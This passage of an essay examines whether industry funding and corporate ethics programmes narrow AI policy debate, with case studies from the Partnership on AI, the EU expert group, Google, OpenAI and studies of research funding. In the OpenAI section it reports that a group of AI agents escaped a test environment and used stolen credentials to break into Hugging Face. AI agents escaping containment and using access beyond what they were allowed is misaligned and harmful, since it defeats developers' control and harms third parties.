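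Supporters of the tools could accept the conditions too. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, described itself as a leader in studying and implementing pretrial risk assessment. Four days after the report was published, its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) welcomed the report, agreed with its principles, and made the case for validated tools, a response close to what Ochigame's colleagues had feared.

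If the colleagues described the draft accurately, the text became stricter between December and April, probably in part because members criticized it. Ochigame instead explains the concession about hearings by arguing that the companies had little to lose from it, since none of the major firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. By the same reasoning, those firms had little to gain from weakening the statement. The bail bill is therefore a poor test of what the Partnership would have done about facial recognition, which its founders developed.

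Green cites a second insider, the human rights organization Access Now, which resigned from the Partnership in 2020. Access Now said that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there and that the Partnership had not changed its member companies' attitudes. But the Partnership's report says that partners contribute to its decisions "but never individually dictate" them. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a non-profit can be outnumbered even if no single company dictates decisions.

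### How S.B. 10 ended

S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020, 56% of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020).

The opponents had little else in common. California Globe's *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* (2020) lists the bail industry, the California Peace Officers' Association, the NAACP and Human Rights Watch as opponents. Local News Matters reported that the bail industry and law enforcement groups wanted to reform the existing system, and that a few vocal civil liberties advocates either opposed the measure or refused to endorse it. Supporters also wanted reform. The official arguments in favor, listed in *Referendum on Law That Replaced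 Money Bail* (2020), came from a county prosecutor and the presidents of a criminal justice reform group and a mental health organization.

The result is little evidence of whether the Partnership narrowed public debate. Critics of algorithms reached an audience of millions and won, but they were on the same side as an industry that wanted to keep cash bail. The vote also didn't ban anything, and some California counties kept using risk assessment. Voters who opposed both cash bail and algorithms could not vote for a third system.

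The Partnership had warned that "the choice is not simply between" cash bail and algorithms. But the ballot offered only those two, because voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a law as written. In this case, the legislature's bill and the bail industry's referendum limited the options more than any technology company's ethics program did.

### The European expert group

Thomas Metzinger's testimony concerns the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted half of its 52 members as industry representatives, with 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM and three from lobbying associations. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organizations that worked on consumer protection and civil rights.

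The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they proposed prohibitions, including on research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practiced in China, automatic identification of people by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger says that industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document, and Taylor and Dencik also reported this. The final guidelines, which the Commission released in April 2019, contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". In slides for a European Parliament seminar that March, Metzinger (2019) had already reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained and called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated".

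Another witness, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, shared Metzinger's disappointment in an April 2019 post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger and Pachl had both been on the losing side, but they came from different professions and gave the same account, which is consistent with the published text. Their accounts establish, about as well as testimony can, that someone proposed a set of prohibitions and others removed them.

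The motive is less clear, and industry did not make all the cuts. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control or develop consciousness. Two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in, and only a footnote survived. Their objection may have had nothing to do with industry, since many AI researchers at the time considered such scenarios far-fetched and Metzinger himself conceded that they were very unlikely. A determined critic could still trace it to industry, because Floridi had agreed to sit on Google's short-lived council.

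Metzinger also judged the guidelines more favourably than many people who cite him suggest. *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, reprints an extract from his newspaper article in which he called them a compromise of which he was not proud but "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject". His belief that the group had dropped its best ideas is consistent with thinking that what remained was better than anything in the United States or China.

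One detail in Pachl's account supports the claim about delay. The group was supposed to discuss legislation as well as ethics, but in November 2018 it suspended its discussion of laws to finish the ethics guidelines, which were running late. Work on ethics thus took time from work on regulation. Klöver and Fanta remark that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter rules. But the interruption lasted only months, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone planned it.

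The High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed a ban in its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which appeared on June 26, less than three months after the guidelines. Dignum and the other founders of the Dutch organization ALLAI had taken part in the group, and ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* highlights 15 of the more than 100 recommendations. The first on its list is to "ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals", and the second is that governments refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance. The group had therefore restored one of Metzinger's prohibitions in substance. Its recommendations on facial recognition were weaker. According to Access Now, which also had a member in the group, they called for stronger limits on biometrics, the technologies that identify people by their bodies, and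 for specific criteria for red lines.

The same group, with the same share of industry members, deleted prohibitions in April and recommended one in June. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had opposed each other over the guidelines, were jointly responsible for drafting the recommendations. Industry's presence alone therefore doesn't explain what happened to the red lines. The purpose of each document may have mattered, since companies were going to apply the guidelines to their own products, while the recommendations were meant for governments. Companies may also have found it easy to give up citizen scoring, which Europeans associated with the Chinese state, just as the Partnership's founders could easily make concessions on bail software.

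Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reported that two critics inside the group, Metzinger and Fanny Hidvegi of Access Now, publicly condemned the new document, much of which merely called for further study. Access Now praised the call for a ban but objected that the document's overriding aim was to get businesses and governments to adopt AI as fast as possible. A document that contains a prohibition but still treats adoption as the goal would be thin in the sociologists' sense.

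The Commission was not bound by any of this. In April 2020, two months after it published a White Paper on AI, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Yet citizen scoring stayed on the European political agenda even though the option had been deleted from one text, and the EU's AI Act later prohibited some forms of it.

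Metzinger counted the AI ethics institute that Facebook financed at the Technical University of Munich as an example of ethics washing. Its head, Christoph Lütge, replied in Times Higher Education that the institute had "no obligation" to Facebook and that what matters is the outcome, whatever the company's motives. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, an investigation of the panel, notes that Access Now, one of the industry's critics, also received money from technology companies. Daniel Leufer of Access Now answered that his organization had criticized the industry's dominance of the panel and pushed for red lines.

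### The people companies pay to handle ethics

Ochigame and Metzinger were both outside the companies. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people who worked inside them. The researchers call employees whose job is to deal with ethical problems across a company "ethics owners", and ask what such employees can do there.

"Owning Ethics" (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) found that ethics owners, the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies, have to work within three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that talented engineers are the right people to solve ethical problems, that the solution to a problem with technology is more technology, and that a company can act ethically only as far as the market allows. An ethics owner who wants to be heard therefore has reason to present a concern as something engineers can fix at a reasonable cost.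 A proposal to abandon a profitable product fits none of the three beliefs.

This explains how options could disappear without a lobbyist removing them. In the supermarket example, an ethics owner at the company that makes the interview software could suggest a test for accents and have it running within a month. The same employee might think that nobody should score interviews by software, but would see little point in saying so to a manager whose team sells it. Green quotes the study's finding that showing how seriously a company takes ethics can matter more "than real changes to a product". If so, companies may put meetings and documents about even modest technical repairs ahead of the repairs themselves.

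Several people describing the same pressures is better evidence than one person's story, and the study included employees who had not quit in anger. But interviews with people who agreed to talk, in one region and at one time, can't show how common those pressures are. The study also doesn't measure how many proposals ethics owners abandoned, or compare them with employees in companies that had no such role. Without an ethics owner, the supermarket's supplier might never have tested for accents.

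The study also complicates the charge that industry money makes research less critical. All three authors worked with Data & Society, a research institute that boyd founded while employed by Microsoft. According to The Intercept, the institute began with a Microsoft grant. Yet the institute produced one of the studies that critics of company ethics cite most.

### Google's ethics researchers

Employees who disagree with their company can risk more than losing the argument. In 2020, while still leading Google's Ethical AI team, Gebru and Mitchell wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and several others on large language models, which generate text after training on enormous amounts of it. They discussed the energy the models consume, the prejudices in the text that developers collect from the internet, and the risk that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. They also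 asked whether developers should keep building larger models and urged them to consider other research directions.

Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the employees' names off it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. In December 2020 Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her.

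Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in a message that the paper had arrived too late for proper review and ignored too much relevant work, such as research on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Reviewers often ask for missing references, so this could be an ordinary scholarly objection. It also fits the critics' theory unusually well, because the research he named offered technical remedies for the problems that had led the authors to ask whether to build such models.

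Later that month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and in at least one case had asked authors to strike a positive tone. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had searched her work email for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had by then apologized that Gebru's departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company.

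Both sides agree that Google tried to keep its name off a paper, but disagree about why. The paper came out anyway in March 2021, at the conference on fairness and accountability that Ito's fund had helped create and Google had sponsored. The dispute brought it many readers who would otherwise never have seen it, and made it one of the most widely read papers in the field. Google's intervention may still have discouraged other employees from writing similar papers, which outsiders could not easily detect.

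### OpenAI's dismissals

The most recent dispute is over AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm caused by acting against their developers' intentions. It began with a security failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A large group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

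About a month later, OpenAI fired researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's program of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR and gave no further detail. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

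OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan reported that OpenAI did not specify what the three had disclosed. The company answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The researchers also worried that OpenAI would retreat from a recent safety commitment, but the company told NPR that it had not abandoned the commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

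Outsiders can't tell from public statements which account is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it selectively against critics, and employees can break such a rule while sincerely trying to make a product safer. To judge, outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages, and know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material.

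In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made their former colleagues still at the company afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Employees in that position resemble the silent professor in Bachrach and Baratz's example. The letter does not measure this fear, and people who have just lost their jobs have reason to describe the consequences as serious.

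The letter also contains evidence that OpenAI's staff could imagine strong measures and support them in public. It credits Wang with coining the term "pacing" for a deliberate approach to how fast AI advances. The petition *Pacing the Frontier* popularized the term by asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among its signatories, but they signed before the dismissals, so it is unclear whether as many would sign today.

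## Who paid for ethics research

An employer can fire a researcher, as Google and OpenAI did, but a company that wants to influence a university professor usually has to do it with money. Grants leave records, so researchers can count them, whereas nobody can count the times a company discourages its own staff. But the records don't show how the money affected a professor's work, since she might have written the same thing without it.

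### Counting the ties

The count that critics cite most often, from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), is now dated. Abdalla and Abdalla examined tenure-track research faculty in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They searched professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. If a CV listed no such money, they recorded "no", and if a professor had published too little information to judge, they recorded "unknown". They counted anyone with at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020 as an ethics author.

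| Group | Funded, among those with known funding | Unknown | Possible share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 118 | 29% to 73% |
| Faculty working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 52 | 36% to 74% |
| Ethics authors | 19 of 33 (58%) | 16 | 39% to 71% |

The last column shows what the share would be if none, or all, of the unknown professors had company money. The share is 58% for ethics authors, which is the figure critics usually quote, and also 58% for AI faculty in general. Companies funded AI research widely, and the count doesn't show that they singled out people who wrote about ethics. The conflict of interest remains, because even a grant for faster software can make a professor reluctant to criticize the donor.

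Abdalla and Abdalla then widened the definition to include doctoral funding, internships, consulting and past jobs. Of the 33 ethics authors whose history they could establish, 32 (97%) had some tie. This definition counts an old summer internship the same as a current grant. The paper discloses that Mohamed Abdalla had himself interned at Google, so he would also count as having a tie.

The sample also covers only four elite departments, which the paper acknowledges can't represent all universities, and it leaves out the law, philosophy and sociology departments where many critics of technology work. Abdalla and Abdalla searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentaries on AI's social effects and found that 10 of 17 had at least one author with past or present ties to a company.

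The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists. In 1954 cigarette makers ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who safeguard public health. The research council they set up spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Its lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer.

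Historians know this because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release their documents. No comparable documents exist for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim to prove intent. They also concede that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. Outside researchers often need a technology company's data to study it. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, because they found that readers otherwise dismissed the problem. They are candid about this, but it means they rely partly on readers' dislike of tobacco where they should rely on evidence.

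A second study, *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), examined the fairness and accountability conference that published Gebru and Mitchell's paper. It found that the conference's sponsors in 2021 included DeepMind, Facebook, Twitter, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable foundations. At least nine members of the conference's steering committee worked for technology companies. The study did not count how many papers had company funding.

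Their main example is much like the supermarket case. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit its product. Pymetrics set the scope of the audit and supplied four of the audit paper's eight authors, including its chief executive. The team tested the software against a US guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The software passed, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

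The audit addressed bias but not the employer's power over applicants. The authors disclosed the arrangement in the published paper, and they could not have examined the source code without the company's permission. Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed, which is plausible but speculative.

More recent counts cover neighboring fields. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, when their data end. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) cites an analysis that found company ties in a much larger share, nearly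 80%, of highly cited machine learning papers from 2018 and 2019. But that analysis also counted papers whose authors worked for companies, and it looked only at the most cited papers, so the size of industry's share depends on which ties and which papers are counted.

### How researchers measure a funding effect

A funding effect is a measured difference in topics or conclusions between research paid for by an interested party and other research. To find one, researchers collect studies of the same question, record who paid for each, and have readers who don't know the funder classify the conclusions. They then check whether something else, such as study quality, could explain the difference.

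In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 written by people with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews didn't explain the difference.

Health researchers have found similar effects for drugs, and Young and colleagues stress that the sponsored trials can be methodologically rigorous. Companies may publish only the favorable ones. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe two other ways funding can skew a field without anyone cheating. In "industrial selection", a company funds scientists who already hold convenient views and doesn't interfere with their work, and the grants help them advance their careers. In "industrial distraction", it funds sound research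 on some other cause of the problem. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on the link between obesity and lack of exercise.

Research topics matter more than conclusions when judging whether ethics talk narrows the options people consider. Ten honest studies of accents and error rates in interview software could all be correct without mentioning the option of letting workers veto its use. In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of industry's influence on health research agendas. The studies that compared topics by sponsor showed that industry tended to favor work on things it could sell.

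The closest equivalent for technology is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers checked 295 social media papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journals' disclosure periods of three to five years. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, though only 20% of all the papers disclosed any. The true share is probably higher than 49%, because when the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

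The researchers also sorted the papers into five topics. If companies had no preference among topics, about half the papers on each should have company ties, and this was roughly true for three topics. Ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests whether users pass on false headlines. That research points toward changing users' behavior. Ties were uncommon in research on how platforms behave, which points toward changing the product.

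Critics of industry-funded ethics would expect this pattern, though it comes from a related field. Its cause is uncertain. Companies may have drawn scholars away from studying platforms, or funded people who already preferred to study users. Either way, the public would be left with more research on users. Papers with company ties also received about twice as much attention as the others. But the researchers did not examine which laws the papers recommended.

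Nobody appears to have tested whether AI ethics authors with company funding recommend lighter rules than authors without it. The closest evidence is a single case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). It concerns a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy, which had 17 authors, five of them with company affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls this a red flag because the article argued for more evidence before lawmakers passed far-reaching rules. But twelve other people signed the same article, so the case can't show that company ties produced the recommendation.

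A proper test would have readers sort the recommendations in policy papers on one technology into self-regulation, moderate regulation and restrictive regulation, without knowing who funded each paper. Finding a comparison group could be difficult, because only one of the 33 ethics authors in Abdalla and Abdalla's study had no company tie of any kind. Comparing scholars who won a company grant with applicants who narrowly missed one would help separate the effect of the money from the company's choice of whom to fund.

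### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) describes the plan. The institute would choose its research questions with an advisory board, and Facebook would "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make them more "actionable". A proposal to study whether a product should exist is hard to make actionable for the company that sells it.

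Lütge, the business ethicist who directed the institute, defended the gift in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He had assurances in writing that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and said he would not have accepted the gift otherwise. No Facebook employees would sit on the advisory board. The money would pay for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, so the institute would be under less pressure to avoid offending Facebook in order to win a second grant. He also accepted that the gift might improve Facebook's reputation.

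Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. When a Green member of Bavaria's parliament asked about the contract that July, the state government replied that it did not have the text, but it ruled out any influence by Facebook, relying on what the university had told it (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). At its opening in October, the institute presented projects on subjects from self-driving vehicles to regulation (AIwire, *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened*, 2019). So the gift did not keep regulation off the agenda, though the list of subjects doesn't show what kind of regulation the researchers had in mind.

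Facebook could have influenced the research by choosing whom to fund, without changing any proposals. It gave the money to an institute whose director already thought that companies could legitimately fund ethics to improve their image. There is no evidence that Facebook chose him for that reason. But under industrial selection, a company has little need to interfere later because it funds people who are already comfortable with its money.

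Metzinger thought the university had damaged its reputation and wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. Magnus Rattray, who directed a data science institute in Manchester, said at the same conference that big technology companies should pay tax and let governments fund such centers, Times Higher Education reported. He then had to defend the company money at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI center, with which he was involved, and said the money was ringfenced for particular projects.

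### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which distributes federal money for research, and Amazon each agreed to commit up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI, according to Parviainen. NSF chose the projects through its usual peer review. On paper, this protects researchers better than the Munich plan, because Amazon had no say in who received the money.

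NSF's call for proposals settled much of the selection before anyone applied. NSF wanted computational research on fairness that would help produce trustworthy AI systems that people would readily accept and deploy. A computer scientist's new way to measure bias fit the call, but a sociologist's plan to compare hiring software with stronger unions did not, however fair the reviewers were. Because NSF wrote the call jointly with Amazon, outsiders cannot tell whether a purely public program would have been broader.

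Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objected to both arrangements in *Nature* in May 2019. He acknowledged the safeguards but thought them insufficient, since Amazon could still use its technical and organizational resources to promote projects it liked. He also objected that NSF was lending the company the credibility of its review process. As Parviainen summarizes his argument, universities give up their critical role when they take industry money to study the moral, political and legal implications of that industry's core business.

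Benkler's objection is about who sets the research questions, so it would hold even if every funded paper were excellent. It is weaker as evidence of narrowing, because he did not compare the projects NSF funded with those a purely public program would have chosen. Computer scientists were also already interested in measuring fairness before Amazon offered to pay for it.

### Newer grants

Company money has since moved toward AI safety. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling very capable AI systems, with support from Eric Schmidt, and selected the recipients itself. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for similar research, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business among its backers. This arrangement is closer to NSF's because a government body runs the fund.

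Ethics grants continue too. OpenAI's non-profit arm gave researchers at Duke University $1 million over three years for work on "moral AI", including algorithms that predict people's moral judgments in medicine, law and business. USC's *Who’s Shaping Tomorrow’s AI Ethics?* says that colleges still lack real safeguards for the integrity of AI ethics research. FAccT began asking authors for more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, but readers learn from these only that a tie exists.

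### What the companies get

Phan and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't dictate the results of the ethics research it funds is still buying a good reputation. In what they call an "economy of virtue", university researchers supply ethical standing and technology companies are the main buyers. That standing is valuable because the researchers are independent. Few people will believe a company's praise of itself, but a respected university's willingness to work with the company carries some weight.

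Universities accept company funding because they need the money. Phan and colleagues describe Australia, where public funding has shrunk and only about 17% of applicants win the leading grant for early-career researchers. Their own project began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars from a publicly supported academy, and they admit noticing that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". Parviainen adds that companies often fund a university rather than an individual scholar, which makes the scholar feel less compromised. Oxford received at least £17 million from Google in the 2010s, mostly for technical research but some for AI ethics.

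This account explains why a company might tolerate criticism from people it funds. It is also hard to disprove, because if funded scholars are polite, the company has captured them, and if they are harsh, they make its support look more generous. To be testable, the theory needs a further prediction, such as that companies keep funding criticism that leaves their business alone and stop when it threatens a major product. Even if funding improves a company's reputation, it may not change which laws people discuss.

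In 2022 the Danish ethicist Anne Gerdes argued that industry influence had narrowed ethical debate by drawing ethicists into helping engineers build values into their products. In her account, ethicists then framed their questions to suit a technical project, so a moral question, such as whether a machine should make some decision, became one about how to design the machine. The Duke grant fits her description because predicting moral judgments is a design problem, which a team could solve without asking whether a hospital should want such predictions.

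Gerdes's argument makes ethicists partly responsible, because they could have asked other questions. Design methods also need not be narrow. Young and colleagues recommend one of them, value sensitive design, over the Pymetrics audit because it acknowledges that the people affected by a product have competing interests. That method dates from the 1990s, well before companies began paying for AI ethics on a large scale, so the money may have made design questions more common without introducing them.

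### Critics with company money

Some people with company ties became the industry's harshest critics. The AI Now Institute had received some company funding, but its 2019 report called for a ban on emotion-recognition software in important decisions about people's lives. The report also called on governments and businesses to halt facial recognition in sensitive settings until adequate rules were in place. As of 2022, the most activist event in the history of the FAccT conference was a fair for self-published magazines that included the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Google's AI ethics team had rented the Barcelona flower shop where the fair took place.

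These examples show that company money doesn't always silence people or keep them from imagining a ban, but they are much weaker evidence about its average effect. Two of the 31 passive smoking reviews by authors with tobacco ties did not conclude that it was harmless, yet the funding effect in that literature was still very large. AI Now also got only part of its money from companies, so it could manage without those donors more easily than a center with a single backer could manage without that backer.

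The critics may even be the people least likely to be influenced by funding. A well-known scholar with several sources of money can call for a ban and still find another grant. A doctoral student on a temporary contract, choosing between a thesis on measuring bias and one on public ownership, has more reason to notice which subject companies pay for. If she chooses to measure bias, no one has censored her, and anyone studying the effects of funding will find no rejected proposal.

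## What the texts include and leave out

Researchers have also looked for narrowing by noting which remedies appear in ethics guidelines, company websites, government reports, legislators' tweets and news articles. These studies are mainly evidence about whether ethics talk leaves fewer options under discussion, since the texts are part of that discussion. They are much weaker evidence about what people can imagine.

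### The early ethics guidelines

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) is the study closest to the critics' claim, but it is now dated, because its newest document is from May 2018. It examines seven prominent statements of values for AI, written by the Partnership on AI, OpenAI, the police supplier Axon, a conference series on fairness in machine learning, the Center for Humane Technology (a group of former technology insiders), the Montreal academics behind the Montreal Declaration, and the human rights organizations behind the Toronto Declaration. Greene labeled passages by theme and revised the labels while reading. Hoffmann and Stark then checked the themes and looked for exceptions.

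Greene and colleagues found that the statements treat AI both as something people design and as something that is coming whatever people do. The Partnership, for example, wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labor market. If AI is certain to arrive, the only question is how to design it well. They noticed that the statements presented doing something new as a moral duty, and not doing something as at most a suggestion. They concluded that no statement offers "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration comes closest, saying that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk to people's rights is too high or impossible to reduce.

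Business decisions also got less scrutiny than design decisions. The Montreal Declaration mentioned the concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies, but the principle that followed was about developing AI that reduces discrimination.

This is good evidence that the seven statements took the goal of building AI as settled, but weaker evidence that industry was the reason. The Toronto Declaration, which Amnesty International and Access Now helped write, also hardly mentioned the option of not building. One of the three researchers who pointed out the omission, Luke Stark, worked at Microsoft Research.

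The finding also doesn't extend to all company ethics texts. The Partnership's tenets set a vague red line by opposing AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Google's principles, which ruled out four kinds of application, appeared a month after the newest statement in the sample.

Larger surveys addressed a different question. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 guidelines from around the world and counted how many included each principle. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), a document had to express a moral preference for a defined course of action to qualify, so a call for a ban could have been included. The report also stresses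 that the guidelines agree more on the names of the principles than on what they mean or how to carry them out.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) checked a smaller set of guidelines against a longer list of topics. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 guidelines and transparency in 15, while only 4 discussed certification for AI products, one of the few listed topics that could become a legal requirement. In 2023, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues did a similar review of 200 documents and found that much the same principles appeared most often.

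These surveys, often cited as evidence of a consensus, don't show whether it included bans. They sort documents mainly by principle, and none of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues list is a ban. A document that demanded an end to facial recognition to protect privacy would presumably count toward privacy, as would one that asked companies to encrypt the images. Neither critics nor defenders of ethics guidelines can therefore use these counts to show whether the guidelines excluded bans.

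### From "ethics" to "safety"

At least one leading company now rarely uses the word "ethics", and may never have used it often. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI had posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8%) contain any form of the word "ethic", and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces the appointment of a compliance chief whose previous job title, at Uber, included "Ethics". OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mention ethics in the text.

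Other words became much more common, including "alignment", the usual term for making an AI system act as its developers intend.

| Word on OpenAI's website | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

OpenAI's research publications mention ethics more often. Wilfley and colleagues found some form of the word in 31 of 180 publications (17.2%). Two of the three that use it most had authors from outside OpenAI, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that the company has more reason to discuss ethics explicitly when it works with academics.

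Keyword counts can mislead because the same word can have different meanings. The same study found 143 uses of "policy" in OpenAI's web articles from 2017, but most of them have nothing to do with government. They come from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, where a "policy" is the rule by which the software chooses its next action. "Safety" can likewise refer to protecting children, testing a product or preventing a catastrophe.

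The counts also depend on how much the company published each year, and they miss ethical discussion that doesn't use the word "ethics", such as an article about biased answers. The count for "ethics" is probably a little low, though the error hardly matters next to 687. The yearly figures for the decade add up to 16 mentions, but 11 articles with one mention and five with two or three make at least 21.

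Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they found significant ethics washing. Their word counts don't support that charge, because a company can't easily deflect scrutiny with a word it almost never uses. They would need evidence that OpenAI used its statements about safety to avoid binding limits, which word counts can't provide.

Much of the critics' argument could still apply to safety. People who talk about making AI safe often assume that somebody will build it, as the early value statements did. Wilfley and colleagues argue that the vocabulary gives more influence to technical and compliance staff and less to social scientists and affected communities. They also cite Karen Hao's book on OpenAI for the claim that the company's executives emphasized catastrophic risks and drew attention away from nearer problems, such as lost jobs. If the supermarket chain reviewed its interview software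 only for safety in this sense, it might check that nobody could tamper with the scores but overlook the accent gap and its own power over applicants.

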